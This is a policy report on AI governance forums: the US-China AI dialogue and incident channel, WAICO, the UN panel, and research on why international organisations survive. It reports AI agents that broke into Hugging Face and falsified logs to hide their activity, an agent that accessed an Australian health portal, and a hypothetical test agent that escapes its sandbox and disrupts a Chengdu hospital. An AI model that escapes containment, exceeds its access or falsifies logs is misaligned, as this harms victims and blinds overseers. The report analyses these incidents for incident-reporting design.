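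The admission rule will help determine whether WAICO can become a forum for rivals. China says it welcomes new members, but if admission required consensus, Pakistan could block India and Russia could block Ukraine. A majority rule would remove these vetoes, but India might still be reluctant to join a body whose founding agreement it had not helped write.

Funding could give China influence under any voting rule. If China pays for most of the staff and training, a poorer member may hesitate to oppose it. The institutes' network lost momentum when its strongest member changed policy, and WAICO could be at least as vulnerable to a policy change in Beijing. A treaty gives WAICO a legal existence that the network lacks, but does not provide another source of money or expertise.

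### What members have told these bodies

Nothing in the resolution or in Tanner and colleagues' account suggests that a government has given the UN panel an unpublished incident report or test result. The panel may consult outside experts informally, and could hear some unpublished details from them. Participants in the July discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how leading laboratories reduce risks beyond what the laboratories publish. Some suggested separating what companies should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. Before the panel could receive this restricted information, it would need a way to protect confidential material, which the resolution does not provide.

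A government is still less likely to admit a failure at the Global Dialogue. The resolution asks for "open, transparent and inclusive" discussions, and a statement to 192 other states, as well as companies and campaign groups, is in effect public. In the condition for sharing set out earlier, q is the chance that someone uses the information against the sender, and here it is about as high as it can be. A government would share only what it was willing to publish. The written submissions may have included some facts that were new to other governments, but they were written for an open conference.

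A Chinese proposal the same week came closer to technical exchange. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. It made the invitation at an AI summit in Geneva run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The invitation did not depend on a vote in the Dialogue, and a Western institute could respond with test methods it had already published. Tanner and colleagues do not report whether anyone has accepted.

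WAICO has had little time to receive any information. In November 2026, China's foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation into operation. Its members may eventually exchange technical standards, training material and open-source software, most of which they could safely publish. They may also tell China about failures they find in Chinese models, since many of them use these models and would want China to fix the faults. Such reports would help China's developers and could reduce accidents. The reports would reach American or European developers only if China passed them on or the members published them.

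## The US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

If an American AI system causes an accident in China, or a Chinese one in the United States, the two governments can respond fastest by talking directly. Their first official dialogue on AI began in Geneva in 2024 and lapsed after one session. In September 2026 they agreed on a new dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents. As with the two-state military channels, seating and decision rules cannot explain why the first dialogue lapsed or why the governments tried again.

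### One session in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a hotline between the two capitals for AI emergencies. The presidents told their officials to start talks in 2024.

The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was quickly disappointed by the Chinese side. Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. They soon turned to US export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

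China's foreign ministry described the meeting more favourably. In its public summary, it called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, and said that both sides recognised the risks of AI as well as its opportunities. It also said that China had taken a stern position on American restrictions. The American and Chinese accounts agree that China complained about the restrictions, but not on whether the rest of the session was useful. The American account comes from unnamed participants two years later and the Chinese one from diplomats writing for the public, so it is hard to know which is more accurate.

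Sullivan thinks China cared more about using AI throughout its economy than about building a system that matches people at every intellectual task, so it saw losing control of such a system as a remote danger. If he is right, China expected little gain from a safer rival (G in the condition for sharing set out earlier). Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in building such a system. He says Chinese companies trail because they lack computing power, and that their leaders admit this.

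In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a report in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, quotes the White House statement, which also called for prudence in developing military AI. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but that is broader than the quoted text, since command and control also includes the sensors and communications that inform the decision. The promise didn't require either side to reveal anything, and neither could check whether the other kept it.

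Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it did not seem particularly interested. The officials held no second session.

### The revival after Mythos

In spring 2026 the US company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm over the model in Washington and Beijing led to discreet discussions of an emergency channel before Donald Trump visited China in May. A senior American official said the two sides had not yet decided what form the channel would take.

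The prospects still looked poor. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI. In April the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this.

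Mythos probably made the danger easier for both governments to take seriously, since a model that can break into hospitals and banks threatens a country whether or not it is trying to build such models itself. But relations had also improved after a trade truce in October 2025. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he thinks Trump is more willing to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. All three changes would make talks more likely, so it is impossible to tell from the revival alone which mattered most.

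### One agreement in two texts

The first session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during a round of trade talks. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A state television report carried by the financial site Wallstreetcn names He and Bessent as the leaders of the AI dialogue too.

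Xi then visited Washington. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's foreign ministry issued its own text. The table draws on *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) for the American version and on The Straits Times for the Chinese one.

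| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text says "AI". Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. But a government looking for an excuse not to report an accident could exploit the difference, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than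 people, and few if any incidents would qualify for the channel under that definition.

Both texts treat the channel as separate from the dialogue. The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the American text gives no start date for the channel. If the governments staff the channel separately, it could keep running when the dialogue stops.

It is less clear which Chinese ministry is in charge of the dialogue. The commerce ministry promised to follow up through the trade talks. Asked on 28 September whether talks between the two countries were enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China would keep in touch through "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also repeated China's view that the UN should be the main channel for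 global AI governance.

### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are among the easier subjects for rivals to discuss.

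In September, Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails on AI. He met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

Bessent then told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's account and that of China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human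 control". Xi did not mention weapons or military decisions in the reported remark.

The 2026 understanding is broader than the nuclear statement of 2024 but much weaker, because its details come from an official of one government. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which military actions are "major", and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds counts as involved.

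### Whether the November exchange took place

The two presidents discussed AI at their meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. The meeting might count as the exchange promised for November, but the presidents' conversation was not the exchange of testing methods he had described, and no official has publicly said that specialists met there.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade talks. The Chinese magazine Caixin also said, in a caption to a commentary published on 24 November, that the next dialogue would take place that month. It is unclear from news coverage up to 4 December whether the session was held.

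A new US-China working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it the following day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. If the AI session took place under the same arrangements, one might have expected the ministry to announce it too. The ministry may have kept quiet because the subject was more sensitive, or the governments may have postponed the session.

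### What the channel still lacks

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Specialists have suggested some answers, most of them in a second report, by VOA.

| Unsettled question | Suggestions so far | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
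| What triggers a warning? | Unauthorised access by an AI agent, or serious physical or economic harm | Access often comes to light before anyone knows the harm |
| Who sends and receives it? | Technical staff at AI safety institutes or new regulators | The trade officials who lead the dialogue do not run computer networks |
| How soon must it go? | No public proposal from either government | A company may take weeks to notice |
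| Who may see it? | No agreed rule | The details that help a victim can also help an attacker |

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed unauthorised access as a trigger for warnings. Chan preferred serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer but more important warnings. Triolo's would catch a problem earlier but could produce too many warnings, because agents may enter foreign websites without harming anyone.

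Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has a reason to report an accident but almost never has a reason to report an attack. She says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that involves nuclear command systems.

Bessent spoke of each side warning the other about incidents involving its own models. This works for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but less well for the many Chinese models with published weights. If someone in Brazil used one of these to break into an American bank, the developer and Beijing might not know. The governments would have to decide whether the state where the developer, the computers, or the user is located must give the warning.

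### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent to find weaknesses in software. On 1 March the agent escapes from its test environment, guesses a password and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies some files and overloads a server, and doctors cannot open patients' records for several hours.

The company may not notice an incident at first. According to VOA, agents built on OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to a government health data portal on 18 June 2026, in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

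OpenAI found out in August, after 44 to 74 of those days had passed. The remaining 10 to 40 passed before the government knew. If a law had required the company to report within three days of discovery, the government would still have waited 47 to 77 days. A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay, but by less than faster detection would have.

In the Chengdu case, the company must next decide whom to tell. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report some critical incidents within 15 days. But the reports go to a state office, not to the federal government, and the law's definition might not cover an intrusion that injures nobody.

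Even if the company informs Washington, a first warning to China could wait for days unless one official has the authority to send it without everyone's approval. The Treasury leads the dialogue with China, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is more likely to have staff who can understand the agent's logs. Criminal investigators may want to keep evidence secret, and intelligence agencies may object to telling China how an American model gets into networks.

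If the commerce ministry in Beijing receives the message, it has to find the officials responsible for hospitals and network security. By then the hospital may have called the police, who can see that the intruder used American computers but can't tell that the intrusion came from a test.

If notice took as long as it did in the Australian case, the US government would learn of the intrusion on 24 May, and Beijing would learn later. Australia is a US ally, and OpenAI's report did not have to go through another government. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not shorten the weeks before the first call.

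### Whether to tell, and whether Beijing would believe it

Once Washington knows about an intrusion, it could keep quiet and hope that China never traces it. Suppose that discovery would do the United States 100 units of harm, because China would assume an attack and might retaliate, while a warning would do 20 units of harm through embarrassment and leaked detail. Warning China is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. A hospital that loses its records for hours will almost certainly investigate, so Washington should warn China. It has less reason to do so if an agent quietly copied one file, even if the same fault might cause a much worse accident later.

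Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how one government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. An early warning could help. Suppose Chinese investigators initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to warn them before they discover the incident in 60 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, since an attacker usually wants to stay hidden. Receiving such a warning would then raise their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 to 86 per cent.

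Once the hospital has caught the intruder, a guilty government would also call it an accident. If an innocent government would say this 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 80 per cent, the claim raises the probability of innocence only from 50 to 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but a late warning is less convincing than an early one.

The contents of the message matter too. Washington could send the times of the intrusion, the addresses of the computers involved and a promise to shut the agent down. The hospital could check the times and addresses against its own records and see whether the traffic stopped. Washington could leave out the model's name and the record of its reasoning, which might help a competitor. But the hospital also needs to know how the agent got in so that it can block the next intruder. Here the agent got in through a weak password, which is safe to reveal.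 If it had found an unknown flaw in software that American hospitals also use, Washington might want to fix the flaw in those hospitals first.

Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If Beijing published the first American warning as proof that American companies are reckless, it would probably receive few others. Even with a well-designed channel, calls can go unanswered, as the American call did during the 2023 balloon crisis.

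### Under the trade talks

Placing AI under the trade talks gives it the attention of a vice-premier and a treasury secretary, who can reach their leaders quickly and order several ministries to cooperate, which the specialists in Geneva could not. Their teams already meet often, and the New York round was their eighth. The presidents are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, for the fourth time in 2026.

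The trade negotiators can also discuss export controls, the complaint that dominated the American account of Geneva, because the controls are part of their wider dispute. China may be more willing to talk about accidents if it can raise chips in the same talks. But it could also offer incident reports in exchange for chips, or withhold the reports until it gets chips. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips, so any such bargain looks unlikely for now.

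A tariff dispute could also stop the AI talks, because China's commerce ministry had placed them under the trade talks. The truce was due to expire in November, and the governments extended it by only two months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). It now expires on 10 January 2027. In early December, Washington warned American companies about new Chinese regulations, and the commerce ministry accused it of double standards, Sky News Arabia reports.

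The trade setting may also protect the AI dialogue, because cancelling a session could mean losing trade talks too. Suppose China values an AI session at 3 units, would lose a further 1 as a penalty for cancelling, and values cancelling as a public protest at 6. It would cancel a session held on its own, since it would lose 4 and gain 6. If cancelling also meant abandoning a trade round worth 20, it would attend.

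This protection disappears if a government can drop AI from the agenda and keep the rest of the round. The loss then falls back to 4, and the protest is worth making again. The farm trade meeting in November shows that one part of the trade talks can go ahead separately while Washington is threatening new tariffs. Neither government has publicly promised to hold the AI sessions regardless of what happens to the other talks.

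The incident channel would be safer outside the trade talks. A permanently staffed office like the US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could keep working during a tariff dispute, and senior officials could still use the trade talks to settle its rules. The office would get less political attention this way, but a duty officer who receives a warning about a hospital mainly needs to know whom to call.

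The dialogue may be hard to expand. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks cooperation is difficult because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In his Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri proposes the modest next step of discussing what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's interest in testing before release, and the governments could compare their rules without reporting any failures.

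### Scientists' dialogues as a fallback

Senior researchers from China and Western countries kept meeting while the official dialogue was idle. Their forum, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, includes Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel. It met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. The last two meetings fell in the 28 months between the official sessions in Geneva and New York.

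In Beijing the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. The red line on cyberattacks is close to the trigger Triolo suggests for the incident channel. In Venice they called for states to require developers to register models and disclose information about them, which would help with the domestic reporting that both governments lack. Officials who resume talks after a long break can start from these texts.

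The red lines also show that such agreement can do little to commit a government. Chinese scientists endorsed them in March 2024, but two months later in Geneva, according to the American account, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern. Researchers who attend meetings on catastrophic risk probably worry about it more than their governments do, so they may reach agreement more easily than officials would.

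Scientists cannot replace the incident channel either. A professor at Tsinghua cannot see an American company's logs, and a researcher at the company would usually need its permission to share them. Even if a warning about the Chengdu hospital reached the professor, Chinese officials would have to work out whether it came from the US government, the company or a worried individual. Scientists could be more useful before an accident, by working through an invented case with lawyers and former officials from both countries to find out which details a hospital needs in the first hour.

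## What studies of many international organisations show

The forums described so far differ in so many ways that comparing a few of them cannot isolate the effect of a single rule. Political scientists have compared hundreds of international organisations to learn why some last longer than others. These studies usually include only bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and a full meeting at least once every ten years, which excludes many of the forums where rivals discuss safety. Most of this research measures survival, but an organisation can survive for decades while its members share little information.

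### How organisations end

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218, or 39 per cent, no longer existed in 2015. About half of these had ended within twenty years of their founding. States had formally dissolved 58 and let 48 fall into disuse. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired, so the New START commission was unusual in ending this way. Her count probably overstates how often cooperation stops, because almost half of the 218 had merged with another body or been replaced by a successor, as the League of Nations was by the United Nations.

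*What Kills International Organizations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2021) combines statistics for 1815 to 2016 with historical cases and identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that organisations end. But shocks don't explain why one organisation survives a war that ends another. Of the 47 organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 31 survived it. The survivors had about twice as many members on average as the others, though their size may be a result of their strength, since successful organisations attract members.

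Counting which organisations survive and which dissolve also fails to identify those that exist mainly on paper. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the activity of international economic organisations since 1950. About 52 per cent were working, 10 per cent were essentially dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies", which still existed but did little. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. However, the link with staffing may arise partly because talented people avoid organisations that are already failing, and economic organisations may differ from those that deal with security.

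Researchers usually count an international organisation as dead once it has gone ten years without meeting. By that rule, the NATO-Russia Council, which last met in January 2022, would not count as dead for lack of meetings until 2032. Recent work therefore tries to describe what happens before an organisation dies. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, proposes tracking an organisation's meetings and output separately and comparing each with its past level. If both hold steady or grow, the organisation is alive. If meetings continue but output falls, it is stagnating, and if both fall for a long time, it is in decline. New kinds of output suggest that it is changing.

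It is hard to tell whether the network of AI safety institutes is stagnating or changing its purpose. Its members still meet, but they have published no joint test since July 2025 and have turned to writing guidance. Gray advises watching such cases over several periods before deciding.

Gray also argues that dormancy can be useful because a dormant organisation keeps its legal authority, records and habits of coordination, so governments can revive it with little effort when politics allow. Her example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the aid ended, its members had no new task for it but continued to meet, and in 1961 they turned it into the OECD. All the members in this example were friendly states. Gray supports her framework with a few cases rather than a test on a large sample, and she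 doesn't estimate how often dormant organisations recover.

### Staff, votes and survival

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tests most directly whether decision rules affect an organisation's survival. It covers 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014. Most were chosen at random, in a sample balanced by region and subject, and a few prominent bodies such as the United Nations and NATO were added. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and nine had become part of another organisation.

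The statistical model estimates the yearly risk that an existing organisation will die, and how much each feature multiplies that risk. The size of the secretariat mattered most. With other measured features held equal, an organisation with more than 50 permanent staff had between about a tenth and a quarter of the yearly risk of a smaller one, depending on the period. Only four large organisations in the sample died. Staff can help an organisation survive by finding compromises between governments, taking on new tasks and looking for other sources of money. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded other governments to pay more.

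The data on staff are also the study's main weakness. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 organisations, and most of the organisations without them had failed. If the literature described an organisation but gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they classed it as small. Some failed organisations may therefore count as small only because nobody recorded their staff numbers, which would exaggerate the benefit of a large staff.

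Majority voting had a less consistent effect. Debre and Dijkstra compared organisations whose founding treaty allowed some form of majority vote with those that had to decide by consensus. Their coefficients imply that at age five, an organisation with majority voting had about six times the risk of death of one with consensus. At about thirteen the risks were equal, and at thirty the organisation with majority voting had a fifth of the risk.

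Debre and Dijkstra suggest that coalitions of voters become stable after the early years, which makes deadlock less likely. Majority voting may also drive out unhappy members early, so that only organisations with compatible members last. The estimate rests on only 12 deaths among 60 organisations with majority voting. It also reflects the rule in the founding treaty, and many organisations that are allowed to vote prefer to seek consensus. The AI forums founded since 2024 are all far less than thirteen years old, so the result gives them no reason to abandon consensus now.

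Exit clauses, amendment procedures, loosely worded mandates and armed disputes between members made no clear difference to whether an organisation survived. The finding on armed disputes is surprising, given the halts in the NATO-Russia councils and the Arctic Council. But the data record only an organisation's end, so a forum that stopped meeting for two years because its members were fighting would be counted as surviving throughout. The finding therefore does not show that meetings continue as normal during wars.

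*The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that 21 major organisations had ended since 1815, although major organisations ended at a much lower rate than minor ones. The large organisations that ended in Debre and Dijkstra's 2020 sample included the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc. Debre and Dijkstra link those two closures to the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

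### When a member leaves

States seldom leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, summarise their research on 488 exits since 1914, found mainly through news reports. About four-fifths were withdrawals, and in the rest the organisation suspended a member. Withdrawals have averaged three or four a year across all countries and organisations, and about half of the states that withdrew later returned.

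One interpretation is that states use withdrawal as a form of bargaining. A state is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members and when its power is declining, since it can expect to have less influence later. About 90 per cent of threats to leave do not end in withdrawal. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and stayed. Nationalist and populist governments were not consistently more likely to withdraw.

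Because the count relies on news reports, it could miss exits from obscure technical bodies, which are the kind most similar to the space debris committee. It also leaves out states that stop attending but remain members. Russia stayed away from New START's commission without leaving the treaty, and China cancelled a meeting under its maritime agreement with the United States without ending the agreement. In forums between rivals, staying away may be much more common than leaving.

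Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also tested whether withdrawals by member states end organisations, in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024). They assembled data on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and estimated the risk of death in the year after a withdrawal, controlling for features such as region, purpose and number of members.

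| Who withdrew | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of death | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | Weak: anything from 0.4 to 6 times fits the data |
| A founding member | 5 times | Moderate: the range runs from 1.4 to about 20 times |
| An economically powerful member | Close to zero | Very weak: too few deaths to give a usable figure |

(The multiples and ranges follow from the published coefficients and standard errors.)

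Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that an average withdrawal does not increase the risk that an organisation will die. Their data are also compatible with a large increase, so it is safer to say they found no clear effect. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported a higher risk when a larger share of the members left, but the published version omits this result, so it deserves little weight.

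The result for founders is stronger, though a founder may leave because the organisation is already failing. When the price of tin fell in the early 1980s, the United States and Brazil, both founding members of the International Tin Council, did not join its next agreement. The council ended in 1990, but falling prices and new technology had made it almost impossible for the council to support the tin price, whoever its members were.

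The figure for powerful states is so extreme that probably no organisation in the data died in the year after one left. It doesn't show that such an exit makes an organisation almost certain to survive, since five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member did eventually die. In some of the other cases, the state returned after reforms, as the United States did to UNESCO in 2003, or the remaining members found more money.

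Survival also varied with an organisation's subject. In the same models, technical and scientific organisations had about half the yearly risk of death of economic ones. The risk for security organisations was about three-quarters higher than for economic ones, although this estimate is only borderline significant. An AI forum that compares test methods looks like a technical body, while one that discusses cyberattacks looks more like a security body. Governments may therefore help a forum last longer by giving it a technical mandate, but it would then deal with fewer of the incidents that worry them most.

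### Why founders choose a voting rule

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue that states design institutions to fit the problems they face. They expect each state to have less control as membership grows, because many vetoes would make agreement too difficult. They also expect states to want more control when the consequences of cooperation are uncertain. This implies that two rivals will each insist on a veto if neither can predict how the other will use a safety report.

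Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton examined voting rules in *Balancing Design Objectives* (2015), using data on organisations founded since the Second World War. In their account, founders want to control what the organisation decides, but they also want members to comply and the organisation to respond to new problems. Unanimity protects each state's control and makes compliance more likely, while majority voting makes it easier to respond to new problems. Weighted votes give more control to the states whose participation matters most. These aims conflict, so an organisation's voting rule partly reflects what its founders were worried about.

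Organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have an exit clause if they decided by majority or weighted vote, perhaps because weak states wanted to be able to leave if they were outvoted. If such an organisation later ends, it is hard to know whether the voting rule, the exit clause or the original mistrust was responsible.

### The selection problem

Suppose there are 100 forums, 50 between rivals and 50 between friends. Rivals distrust each other, so 40 of their forums choose consensus, while only 10 of the friends' forums do. Whatever the decision rule, 60 per cent of the rivals' forums fail and 20 per cent of the friends' forums fail.

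| | Consensus forums | Failures | Majority forums | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between rivals | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Between friends | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 26 (52 per cent) | 50 | 14 (28 per cent) |

In this example, consensus forums fail almost twice as often as majority-voting forums, even though the decision rule has no effect. A researcher who compared only the totals would advise rivals to adopt majority voting, which would not change how often their forums fail.

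Researchers could address this by comparing rivals with rivals, but they would first need to measure distrust. Debre and Dijkstra use differences in members' votes at the UN General Assembly, along with armed disputes between members. UN votes are a poor guide to whether one government would trust another with a secret. In the vote on the UN's AI panel, for example, many American allies voted with China and Russia against the United States, but they would presumably still rather show a sensitive test result to the United States than to China.

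Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge a similar problem with their main result. Powerful states may give large staffs to the organisations they already want to keep, in which case that support, rather than the staff, would explain survival. They leave the question open. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas try to separate cause from symptom by using each organisation's features from the year before and reading the history of individual cases. These steps help, but an organisation may have been in trouble for much longer than a year before a founder leaves.

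A change of rule within one organisation would be better evidence, since the members and their relations would stay roughly the same. But such changes are rare. Debre and Dijkstra found that most treaties keep their original provisions on voting and exit. When governments do change a rule, as with Russia's seat at NATO in 2002, it is usually because their relations have changed.

These studies share another selection problem, which no control variable can fix. Rivals who distrust each other completely never create a forum, so they are missing from all the data. The forums that can be studied have members who already had some reason to talk, and this probably makes cooperation between rivals look easier than it is.

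### Bodies that can protect secrets

Research on secrecy more directly addresses what makes states share information. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson examine a common dilemma. A government may know that another state is secretly breaking a rule and want others to act, but sharing its evidence could reveal how it spies. An international organisation can help if it can receive, check and act on the evidence without passing it to every member.

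For their nuclear evidence, Carnegie and Carson collected data on when governments gave intelligence to the IAEA to help it find secret weapons programmes, and compared these data with cases of suspected nuclear proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to better protection, because the agency made important changes after inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991, and that discovery also gave governments a strong reason to share more.

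They apply the same argument to war crimes trials. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia allowed governments to give prosecutors confidential information on condition that it not become public without their consent. Prosecutors could use it to find other evidence to present in court. This let a government help a prosecution without explaining in public how it had intercepted a general's telephone calls.

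An AI forum could protect sensitive information by limiting how many recipients see it. In the earlier example, State A expected to lose 57 units by sending its summary to 28 members. If A instead gave the summary to one trusted secretariat with a 3 per cent risk of misuse, its expected loss would be 3 units. The secretariat could send members the lesson without A's name or the technical details, much as the reactor operators' association shares good practices but keeps its reviews confidential. A would still gain if the lesson made its rivals safer.

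This finding is more promising than any result on voting rules, but in the nuclear and war crimes cases, governments wanted to expose somebody else's wrongdoing. An AI incident forum would need them to report their own failures, and a secure office cannot make them want to do that. Rivals would also have to trust the people in the office. If it employed both American and Chinese analysts, each government might suspect the other's nationals of reporting home, but an office without either might lack the expertise to understand the reports.

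A protected channel also gives power to whoever supplies the secrets. Members who cannot see the evidence must accept the secretariat's judgement of it, and the secretariat depends on the few states with good intelligence. China might object if an AI body acted on American evidence that China was not allowed to examine.

### How far the results apply to two-party talks

The studies of survival offer little evidence about talks between two states, because they usually define an international organisation as having at least three members. That definition excludes the US-China AI dialogue, the naval reviews and the New START commission. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also removed two small organisations that had dissolved after members left, because a withdrawal from so small a body can itself end the organisation. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means that their finding about average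 withdrawals doesn't cover the situation Washington and Beijing are in, where either side's departure ends the talks.

The protection that comes from a large staff is also hard to reproduce. When one government cut its funding to the UN's refugee agency, the agency could ask dozens of others for help. Officials who run a two-party dialogue work for one of the two governments and have nobody else to turn to. Even permanently staffed offices like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would have to close if their governments ordered them to.

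The research on bargaining and return seems easier to apply. An absence need not be permanent in talks between two states either: the US-China maritime talks resumed after less than two and a half years, and the official AI dialogue after 28 months. A government that leaves to win a concession has a reason to come back, and its counterpart can make returning easier by keeping the old texts and contacts ready. But the figure of about one half comes from formal organisations that continued to exist while the state was away, and when one of two parties stops talking, there may be no organisation left to rejoin.

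Of the AI forums, the World AI Cooperation Organization most resembles the organisations in the studies, because it has a treaty and dozens of members. Many international organisations fail in their first decades, and this one would probably be safer if it had a large permanent staff and did not lose a founder. The network of AI safety institutes had no secretariat at its founding, and the UN's Global Dialogue is part of an existing organisation, so the standard data do not count it separately. The number of treaty organisations that have failed is therefore at best a rough guide to whether these two forums will last.
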